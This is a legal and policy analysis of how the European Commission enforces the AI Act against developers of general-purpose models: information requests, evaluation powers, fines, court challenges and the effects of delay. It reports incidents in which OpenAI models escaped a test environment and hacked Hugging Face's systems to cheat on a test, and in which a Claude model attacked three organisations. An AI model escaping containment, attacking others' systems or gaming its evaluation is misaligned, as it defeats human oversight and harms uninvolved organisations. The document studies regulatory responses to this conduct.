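The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for AI models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked another company during a test. Over the next four months, it questioned American labs about how they secure, test and monitor their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding, order or fine against any developer under these rules.

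### From questions to fines

The Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents and information. If the answers do not show whether the company complies, it can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

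The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators use a lab's model through a programming interface, as a paying customer would. The Commission can also demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and access to the servers it runs on. Evaluators may inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. The lab may have to give them all the access its own employees have, and sometimes more. The Commission can also make the lab switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

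The Commission can test a lab's model directly if it has enough skilled people. European data regulators had to rely on published laws and official assurances to judge what American intelligence agencies did with Europeans' data.

The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so an AI Office that cannot run evaluations cannot use this power. The Commission can also order a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding through a formal decision. Such a decision would count as the first step of the transfer cycle.

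Fines come last, and the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion. The maximum is lower than under the DSA or the DMA. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores an order, refuses access to a model, withholds information or gives misleading answers.

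Only a fine requires a formal proceeding. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in writing and let it see the case file. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the violation was continuous, that period starts on the day the violation ended. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments, the information it provided was misleading, or the model's risks change significantly.

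If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, even before opening a proceeding.

Models released before August 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, have an extra year and do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. Labs replace their commercial models every few months, so the later deadline matters most for open models such as Llama, which people can keep using after the developer has replaced them. It might also matter for updates, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat versions that a developer builds from the same original training run as one model. A lab could therefore try to argue that a recent release is legally an old model.

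### The requests of August 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced the first use of these powers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

Sources disagree about when the requests went out. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Other accounts give 29 August or 1 September, the latter in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The earliest date is the most likely, because Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later dates may refer to further batches of letters.

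The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. It sent its safety questions to a smaller group, which Virkkunen described only as including some developers of the "most advanced" models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they were among them.

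The copyright requests may have gone to more companies because outsiders can more easily spot a missing summary of training data than weak security around a lab's models.

The safety questions covered three subjects, which Virkkunen described in the interview and in two speeches in October:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how labs protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, it also wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
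- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access outside evaluators get and what labs do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how labs keep track of the way people use a model after its release.

These subjects closely follow the duties in Article 55 and the Code of Practice. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with each of its chapters. He found the Office very cooperative before August.

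Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This informal contact saves cooperative companies some paperwork, but a company risks a fine for a misleading answer only when the request is formal.

### What a "simple" request can compel

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", a term used in EU antitrust cases. In those cases, a company can ignore a simple request without being fined, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To force a reply, the Commission adopts a formal decision and can then fine the company for not answering.

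The AI Act requires providers to supply the information the Commission requests, and it lists failure to do so among the grounds for a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not respond to the first, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores the second request too. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission can fine a company after the first request but intends to warn it before doing so.

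A simple request gets the AI Office documents but not access to a model, and the Commission cannot use it to make a lab change anything. The Office has to take much of what it receives on trust until it evaluates the model itself. A request can still be useful later, because a lab that has described its security in writing will find it hard to give a different account after an incident.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the testing exemption

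In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to get out. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

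The incidents involved loss of control and cyberattacks, two of the risks that signatories of the Code must always assess. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This lets developers experiment without first meeting the rules for a finished product, which is reasonable as long as the experiments don't affect anything outside the lab.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute over this exemption public on 14 October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He believed that the legislators never imagined agents escaping during a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

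Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also cites an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

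Parts of the Act support a broad reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of selling and using it. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which can happen well before release. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI's models left their test environment without anyone having planned it.

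However, none of these provisions cancels the exemption, and its wording offers little support for the official's reading. The exemption covers testing before release and does not end when the testing goes wrong. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for holding somebody responsible for an escape, but a weaker argument that the legislators gave this job to the AI Office.

The Commission would have a stronger case about a model that reached the market. A lab that released a model after it had escaped in testing should have addressed the escape in its risk assessment for that release, and the exemption would no longer help. This could matter for OpenAI, because one of the two models was its flagship. Euronews reported, however, that both incidents happened before the models were on the EU market.

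OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The notification does not settle whether the Act applies, since a careful company might report an incident just in case.

A fine would also raise a timing problem. The duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but the provision on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, after both incidents. A company could argue that fining it for what happened in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid this objection by showing that the same weaknesses continued into August.

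### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both labs voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but Euronews reported that the Office considered these documents insufficient. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both labs, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day on models that had escaped human control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel also discussed self-improving AI systems and how far developers can still monitor their models. The experts warned Virkkunen that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices were inadequate, and that many incidents might go unreported.

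In November the Commission pressed the two companies for more detail. According to Uuk, summarising an article in Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which parts of the EU they had affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

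These questions correspond to the legal difficulties. If the Act applies only once an escape affects the EU market, the Commission needs to know where the effects were. If it can fine companies only for failures after 2 August, it needs to know what they changed and when. The question about monitoring concerns future models as much as the July incidents. If developers can no longer follow what a model is doing, they will find it harder to report its risks accurately.

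Both companies had replied by early December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. But people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory goes further than the official's position in October, because the violation would include the lab's conduct before the escape. It would therefore conflict more directly with the testing exemption.

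American authorities have also been asking about safety incidents. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents. This makes it harder for Washington to portray the European questions as discrimination against American companies.

### The AI Office's capacity and its critics

Published counts of the AI Office's safety staff vary slightly. In June Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, that more than 40 of over 140 employees worked in the safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July Stan put the unit at 36 people. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests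 Regulators* that a Commission official put it at 38, with another 34 in the team for regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office. The counts probably differ because the sources counted at different times and included different people.

The Code was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra safety duties. In that case, 38 people would be roughly three to eight per company, enough to read reports and ask informed questions. That is not many for examining the weights and internal state of several new models a year, especially since the labs know their own systems far better.

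The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models and can choose members of the Scientific Panel without a separate selection procedure. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. The Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead adviser for its scientific work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also opened a confidential channel for people who work at AI companies to report violations. The channel may help more than a few extra inspectors would, because an employee can report a test that never appeared in the company's documents.

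Critics worried about the Commission's willingness to act as well as its resources. Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained that Europe had been silent about the Hugging Face hack. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials responded on 31 July, but only in general terms, saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security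 risks.

The open letter to EU leaders in November was more demanding. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell supported it. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests by using its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They argued that AI systems had already escaped control and attacked European computer systems.

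The Commission replies that it has started enforcing the rules but prefers to work with the companies where it can. An official told Soares that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In October Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

The critics' case is hard to judge after four months. The Commission opened its first DMA cases against Apple, Meta and Google less than three weeks after the companies had to comply, but it could see from outside how their app stores and consent screens worked. Under the DSA it took almost four months to open its case against X. A formal AI Act case in December or January would come four to six months after enforcement began, which is not unusually slow. It is more worrying that the Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model. The July incidents gave it an obvious reason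 for one, and without an evaluation it cannot order a lab to reduce a systemic risk.

There is no sign so far that trade pressure has deterred the AI Office. It sent its first requests for information a month after Trump had promised to punish the EU for fining Google. But such requests place little burden on a company, and Washington has less reason to retaliate over them than over a fine. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or early January, USTR will still be taking comments on its proposed 15% tariff on European goods.

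## How an AI Act decision could be challenged in the EU courts

By early December 2026, no lawsuit by a developer over the AI Act's model rules had become public. The labs have had little to sue over, because the Commission has mostly sent them questions. They apparently let the deadline pass, in about mid-October, for challenging the Commission's July regulation on model evaluations and fines directly in the General Court. They lose little by this, since a lab that sues over a later decision can still argue that the regulation behind it is unlawful.

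A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring the first case. Apple and X both went to court over their platform fines.

### What a lab could attack

A lab can challenge only an act that binds it, so a lot depends on the form the Commission chooses.

The earliest challenge could be to a model's classification as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a lab that notifies the Commission of a model above the compute threshold may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra safety duties apply and the lab could sue. It could also sue if the Commission designated a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The lab can ask for a designation to be reassessed every six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

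Requests for information are harder to challenge. The AI Office's "simple" requests of August 2026 are probably not binding acts, so a lab might have to refuse to answer and then contest the fine, which is a risky way to test a legal point. A formal decision demanding documents or access to a model would be easier to challenge.

In a 2020 antitrust case, the Commission demanded Meta's internal documents that matched long lists of search terms. Meta challenged the demands, but the General Court upheld them in 2023. SCL's *Advocate General proposes appeal in abuse of dominance case should be dismissed* (2026) reports that Meta's appeal was still pending in March 2026, just after an advocate general had recommended that the Court of Justice dismiss it. The recommendation does not bind the court.

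A lab could also challenge an order to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, an urgent ban issued before a formal case, or a fine. It could not challenge the opening of a case or preliminary findings, because these are only steps toward a decision.

### Grounds and time limits

The lab has two months from the day it receives the decision, plus a standard ten days that the court allows for distance. The EU treaty gives it four grounds:

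- the Commission had no power to adopt the decision;
- it broke an essential procedural rule, for example by not giving proper reasons;
- it broke the AI Act, the Charter or another rule of EU law, which includes getting the facts wrong or acting disproportionately;
- it used its powers for a purpose they do not serve.

In a case about the July break-ins, the lab would probably argue first that the Commission lacked the power to act, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) gives the Commission some support, arguing that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. But a model that a company uses internally differs from one that escapes during a test, and no court has ruled on either.

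The US government might join such a case. On 24 September 2026 it applied to intervene on the side of X and Elon Musk, who are suing over the €120 million fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). B.T.'s *USA's regering vil slutte sig til Musks sag mod EU-bøde til X* (2026) reports that Brett Shumate, who heads the department's civil division, said the Commission was extending its authority to American companies that do not operate within its jurisdiction. This argument is weak for a company with millions of European users, as it would be for a lab that sells its models in Europe. It would be stronger if the Commission punished a lab for something that happened in an American test environment.

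The court may not let the US government intervene. It rejected an earlier US attempt to intervene in Apple's case over a €13 billion Irish tax bill, according to 杨's *美国政府支持马斯克，寻求加入X与欧盟1.2亿欧元罚款诉讼*.

Procedural arguments are often easier to win than technical ones. EU judges decide legal questions for themselves, but on complex technical assessments they mostly check that the evidence is accurate and complete and that it supports the conclusion. A lab would find it hard to persuade them that its cybersecurity tests were good enough if the AI Office had given sound reasons for concluding otherwise. It would be easier to show that the Office had ignored the lab's evidence.

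The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) could lead to procedural disputes. A lab's written reply to the preliminary findings may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. The lab sees the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted file, and even they can lose access to some documents in exceptional cases. A lab could complain that the people who understood its model best could not see the full evidence against it.

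### Suing does not suspend the decision

A Commission decision still applies while the company challenges it in court. To delay it, the company must ask the court's president for interim relief and meet three conditions. It must have a serious legal argument. It must show urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. And its interest in a delay must outweigh the public interest in applying the decision immediately.

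Most companies fail to show urgency because judges usually treat lost money as reparable. ByteDance asked for relief from its designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA, arguing that compliance could expose secrets about how TikTok profiles its users. The president refused on 9 February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown that such disclosure was likely.

Amazon got further. The Commission had designated its store under the DSA, which required Amazon to publish an archive of the advertisements on it. The General Court's president suspended that duty in September 2023. The Commission appealed, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice reinstated the duty six months later, in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but he gave more weight to the public interest in applying the DSA without years of delay.

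An AI lab would have its best chance of getting a demand suspended if the Commission asked for its model's weights, because a leak would be irreversible. Meta won partial relief in its documents case. In October 2020 the court's president ruled that the Commission could examine sensitive personal documents only in a secure data room with Meta's lawyers present. A lab might get similar conditions on access, which would protect its secrets without stopping the evaluation. It would find it harder to get an order to fix a dangerous model suspended. The transparency of advertising outweighed Amazon's interests in its case, so the risk of a serious cyberattack should also outweigh a lab's lost sales.

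A fine is the least burdensome decision for a company while its court challenge is pending. EU budget rules let the company provide a bank guarantee instead of paying, and if it pays and then wins, the Commission must return the money with interest.

### How the platform companies have fared

| Company | Decision attacked | General Court | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | DMA designation, September 2023 | Lost, July 2024 | Adviser proposed dismissal, October 2026 |
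| Apple | DMA designation, September 2023 | Lost, July 2026 | Possible on points of law |
| Amazon | DSA designation, April 2023 | Lost, November 2025 | Pending |
| Zalando | DSA designation, April 2023 | Lost, September 2025 | Pending |
| Meta and TikTok | DSA supervisory fees, November 2023 | **Won, September 2025** | Commission appealed, November 2025 |

ByteDance's case is the most useful guide to a dispute over whether a model carries systemic risk. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company above certain size thresholds is a gatekeeper, much as the AI Act presumes that a model above a compute threshold carries systemic risk. Both laws let the company contest the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments".

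The General Court agreed to an expedited procedure (General Court of the European Union, 2024) and ruled eight months after ByteDance sued. It held that ByteDance's arguments did not call the presumption into question with the required high degree of plausibility. The appeal has been much slower. ByteDance filed it in September 2024, and 15 judges heard it in May 2026, when its lawyer argued that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also use rival platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

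In October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court to reject the parts of the appeal that it had asked him to consider. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that under Biondi's approach, a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling" and it must submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel criticises this as the reverse of competition law, where the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can produce new evidence in court.

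If the Court agrees with Biondi and later reads the AI Act the same way, a lab that first presented its best safety evidence in court would be too late. The AI Act may even be stricter, because a lab has to "demonstrate" that its model does not present systemic risks, whereas a company under the DMA has to cast enough doubt on the presumption. But a presumption about market power rests on long experience, and training compute is a much cruder guide to danger, so a court might be more sympathetic to a lab with good test results.

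Amazon challenged the DSA itself, arguing that its threshold of 45 million users violated Amazon's rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, because an online shop does not pose the same risks to society as a social network. The General Court answered that legislators have wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that very large marketplaces also pose systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal products. A lab that called the AI Act's 10^25 threshold arbitrary could expect a similar answer. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that Amazon has appealed and the Commission has cross-appealed. Peers also notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its DSA list in August 2026, so OpenAI now faces the kind of designation that Amazon contested.

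Apple lost its main challenge to its gatekeeper designation after almost three years, and the court refused to consider its complaints about iMessage, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports. The Commission had investigated iMessage but decided not to designate it.

Meta and TikTok won their challenges to the Commission's decisions on their DSA supervisory fees because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The DSA, which makes the largest platforms pay for their own supervision, required the method to be in a delegated act, a general measure that Parliament and the member states' governments can veto. The Commission had put it in the individual decisions instead, as MHC's *EU General Court issues judgments on the Digital Services Act* explains. The court annulled the decisions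 but kept their effects in place provisionally, so the companies did not get their money back at once. The court did not settle their complaints about how the Commission counted users, according to MLex.

A lab could try the same argument. The AI Act requires the Commission to use a delegated act to change the compute threshold, but the Commission used ordinary guidelines to explain how to count compute and when several versions count as one model. If it classified a model by treating those guidelines as binding, the lab could argue that the Commission had made law in the wrong form. Winning would probably gain the lab a few months or years, after which the Commission could adopt the same rule in the proper form.

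### Intel and the long fight over a fine

Judges can normally only uphold a decision or annul it, in whole or in part, but they have more power over fines. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines the European Commission imposes under that article, so it may cancel, reduce or increase them. Increases are very rare, but the possibility gives companies some reason not to bring hopeless cases.

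Intel's antitrust case is the best-known example of how long such a dispute can last. In May 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion, then a record. Intel had given computer makers rebates for buying nearly all their processors from it, and had paid some of them to delay or cancel products with chips from its rival AMD.

The General Court upheld the Commission's fine against Intel in full in June 2014. In September 2017 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the General Court had not examined Intel's argument that its rebates could not have driven out an equally efficient competitor. The General Court reconsidered the case and annulled the fine in January 2022, finding the Commission's economic analysis incomplete. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in October 2024.

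The Commission had already imposed a new fine of €376 million in September 2023, before that result. This fine covered only the payments to delay rival products, because the finding about them had survived. In December 2025, more than 16 years after the original decision, the General Court reduced it to about €237 million.

Since Intel's 2017 victory, the Commission has had to analyse a company's evidence that its conduct could not have excluded competitors. That is a competition law rule, but a lab could ask for a similar one if the AI Office fined it without seriously considering its test results.

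Such scrutiny can hurt the Commission even when it is broadly right. The Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019 over AdSense advertising contracts, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2024. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine* that Advocate General Juliane Kokott concluded in November 2026 that the judges had demanded too much of the Commission, but that the fine would have to be reduced anyway.

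### A worked example: a lab with $50 billion in turnover

Suppose that in January 2027 the AI Office asks a lab how it tested a new model for cyberattack risk, and concludes from the answers that the tests were inadequate. The lab has a yearly turnover of $50 billion, so any fine would be capped at 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. The cap depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which in EU fine cases normally means the year before the decision. If the lab's turnover doubled during the investigation, the cap would double to $3 billion.

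The fine would probably be well below that. Apple, Meta and Google paid between 0.15% and 0.25% of turnover under the DMA, which here would be $75 million to $125 million. Meta's fine for data transfers was a little over a quarter of the legal maximum, and the same share here would be about $400 million. This example assumes the Commission chooses $400 million.

| Stage | Quicker precedent | Slower precedent |
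|---|---|---|
| Request to formal case | 2 months (X, DSA) | 4 months (OpenAI and Anthropic, if cases open around the new year) |
| Formal case to decision | 13 months (Apple and Meta, DMA) | 28 months (Google, DMA) |
| Decision to General Court judgment | 31 months (Amazon, DSA) | 61 months (Intel) |
| General Court judgment to end of appeal | At least 27 months (ByteDance, DMA) | 46 months (Google, Android fine) |
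| **Total** | **At least 73 months** | **139 months** |

On the quicker path, the lab would receive its fine in April 2028, lose in the General Court in late 2030 and lose its appeal no earlier than February 2033. On the slower path, it would receive the fine in September 2029 and the final judgment in August 2038.

The faster court cases were disputes about designations, which involve less evidence than fines. A case about whether a lab tested a model properly would probably take longer. Google's Android case alone took eight years, from the fine in July 2018 to the final judgment in July 2026. If the Court of Justice sent the lab's case back to the lower court, as it did with Intel's, even 2038 would be an optimistic end date.

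The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Every request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and the period stops running while a decision is before the courts, so the lab cannot win by waiting for it to expire. If the judges annulled the $400 million fine because the Commission had withheld a document, the Commission could correct the mistake and fine the lab again.

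In the meantime, the lab could cover the $400 million with a bank guarantee. If the decision also required better tests, the lab would have to carry them out from the start unless it won interim relief.

### What people who want stricter enforcement could do

Someone who thinks the AI Office is too lenient with a lab has no path to the Court of Justice comparable to the one Schrems had. He needed only a Facebook account to start a complaint that could reach the Court.

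The AI Office accepts complaints from the public only about AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain all the duties of model developers. A ChatGPT user could therefore complain about the product, but not formally complain that OpenAI had not tested the underlying model enough.

Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks them to give their names, explain why they qualify, and provide reasons and, if possible, evidence. If the Commission opens a formal case after such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing the case. The complainant could then challenge the decision to close it,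 but would have to show standing. The regulation sets no procedure for complaints that the Commission does not act on.

These companies are also unlikely to press safety concerns. A start-up depends on the lab for its product and is more likely to complain about missing documentation than about weak testing for biological weapons risks. Campaigners could build a product on a model to qualify as downstream providers, but the Commission might question whether they really were.

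If the Commission did nothing, a critic could consider bringing an action for failure to act. The applicant must first formally call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. If the Commission takes no position in that time, the applicant has another two months to sue. But a reply saying that the Commission sees no reason to act counts as a position and usually ends the case. Private applicants can sue only over a failure to adopt an act that would be addressed to them or concern them directly and individually. A fine on OpenAI would be addressed to OpenAI, so a critic would have to show that it concerned them directly and individually. Under the Act, the Commission "may" fine providers, so a duty to do so would be hard to prove.

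The same problem of standing would arise if the Commission accepted weak commitments from a lab and made them binding. That decision would be the closest equivalent to an adequacy decision, but an ordinary citizen could not challenge it directly, because it would affect them no differently from everyone else. A competitor that had taken part in the procedure would have a better chance of establishing standing.

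The remaining route is through national courts. Someone harmed by a model could sue the lab in their own country, claim that it had broken the AI Act and ask the judge to refer a question to the Court of Justice. If the lab defended itself by pointing to commitments that the Commission had accepted, the judge might have reason to ask whether the decision accepting them was valid. But it is uncertain whether private claimants can rely on the Act's rules on models, since the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them. Peers notes that the courts have not settled the similar question under the older DSA.

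Consumer organisations may be better placed than individuals to bring a case. The AI Act was added to the list of laws over which approved organisations can bring collective actions, seeking both compensation and an order to stop a violation. They would still have to show that the violation harmed or could harm consumers, and persuade the judge that the Commission's exclusive power does not bar the action.

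The questions a national judge refers must also be relevant to the dispute. A Hungarian press publisher, Like Company, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot had used the publisher's articles in its answers. The court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice about those answers and about the training of Gemini's models. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court in November to treat the questions on training as hypothetical and inadmissible, partly because nothing indicated that Google had trained the models on the publisher's articles.

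Schrems avoided this difficulty because Facebook's transfer of his data was enough to support a complaint. Someone worried about an inadequately tested model would have to show how the missing tests affected them, which is nearly impossible before the model has caused any harm.

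## What delay or compromise would do to the safety requirements

A court case over the first fine under the AI Act's model rules could last into the 2030s, but the lab would still have to follow the rules in the meantime. Waiting two or four years to test a model or order a lab to change anything would do more damage. The amount would depend on which of the four duties on systemic-risk models the AI Office was slow to enforce.

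### What a late regulator could still check

Of the safety requirements, evaluation leaves the best records. The AI Office can see from a lab's reports which tests the lab ran, when, on which version of the model, and how much access outside evaluators had. The reports reveal much less about how hard the testers tried. If they used only a few clumsy prompts to ask the model for help with a cyberattack, the result would look reassuring, and the Office would have to run better tests itself to check it. The Act requires developers to keep their compliance documents for ten years, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Office could therefore still prove in 2030 that a lab had skipped a test in 2026. But the lab would have released the model long before, and might not have kept a copy to test.

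For risk mitigation, the Office can read a lab's safety framework and check whether the lab followed it. Documents are poor evidence of whether the safeguards work, but testing them is fairly easy, because an evaluator with an ordinary customer account can try to get the model to help with a weapon. Delay does harm because people can misuse a model with weak safeguards for as long as it is on sale, and a fine four years later does not undo the damage. With an open model the problem lasts longer, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards and keep using the model.

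An incident report is most useful in the first few weeks, when other labs can still look for the same weakness in their own systems, so the Code sets short deadlines. Besides the two-day limit for critical infrastructure, CSIS lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Office can compare a report with the lab's logs, but if a lab reports nothing, access to the model would not help much, and the Office would need to hear about the incident from an employee or a victim. Two years later, the Office could still punish the lab for hiding the incident, but the warning would have lost most of its value.

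Delay would probably do the most harm to cybersecurity. Security policies and audit certificates show what a lab plans to do, but inspectors need access to its servers to check whether it has done so. A lab cannot undo the theft of its model weights. Good security also takes a long time to build, so a lab that started only when a regulator insisted might leave its newest models exposed for another year or more.

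Labs might comply without inspections if they expected later fines to be large and likely enough. Suppose a lab with $50 billion in yearly turnover expects a $400 million fine in four years. If it can earn 10% a year on the money until then, the fine costs it about $273 million today. If it also sees only a one-in-four chance of being fined, the expected cost falls to about $68 million, or 0.14% of a year's turnover. A lab that took safety seriously under those conditions would do so mainly for other reasons, such as its reputation or fear of an accident.

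### Court cases and model releases

Privacy Shield stood for 48 months before the Court struck it down. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in November. At that pace, Google would release about 120 models in 48 months. It probably won't maintain that pace for four years, but if it did so for only 13 months, the time the Commission needed for its quickest DMA fines, it would still release about 32 models.

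Slow courts did less harm in the transfer disputes than they would under the AI Act. Section 702 worked in much the same way in 2020, when the Court of Justice ruled on it, as when Congress enacted it in 2008, so the judgment still described the law in force. A judgment on how a lab tested one model would come long after the lab had replaced that model. It would still be useful if it settled a general question, such as whether the Act applies when a model escapes during a test, because the answer would also apply to later models.

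The danger can also grow before enforcement begins. In April 2026, a few months before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on AI models, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Three months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The EU's AI rules are a "rigidity trap", too heavy to absorb rapid technical change and difficult to amend, according to a study summarised in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*. This is a fair criticism of the Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems. It applies less to Article 55, which is vague enough to cover next year's models, or to the Code, which can change without new legislation. But vague duties depend more on an active regulator, because labs need someone to tell them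 what "adequate" security means for the latest model.

### Compliance on paper

The easiest compromise would require no change to the law. Labs would keep sending the AI Office their frameworks and reports, and the Office would file them without testing any models or objecting to lenient risk thresholds. Much the same happened with data transfers after 2020, when many companies documented why they considered the risk small and kept sending the same data.

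The paperwork would have some value, because a lab has to think about which risks it will accept before it can write them down, and employees can cite the document when managers want to rush a release. But a written framework is weak evidence of what a lab does. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and may grade harshly, but the companies could have reported more tests. CSIS also cites a tracker of the safety promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, in which Anthropic got the highest grade, a B–.

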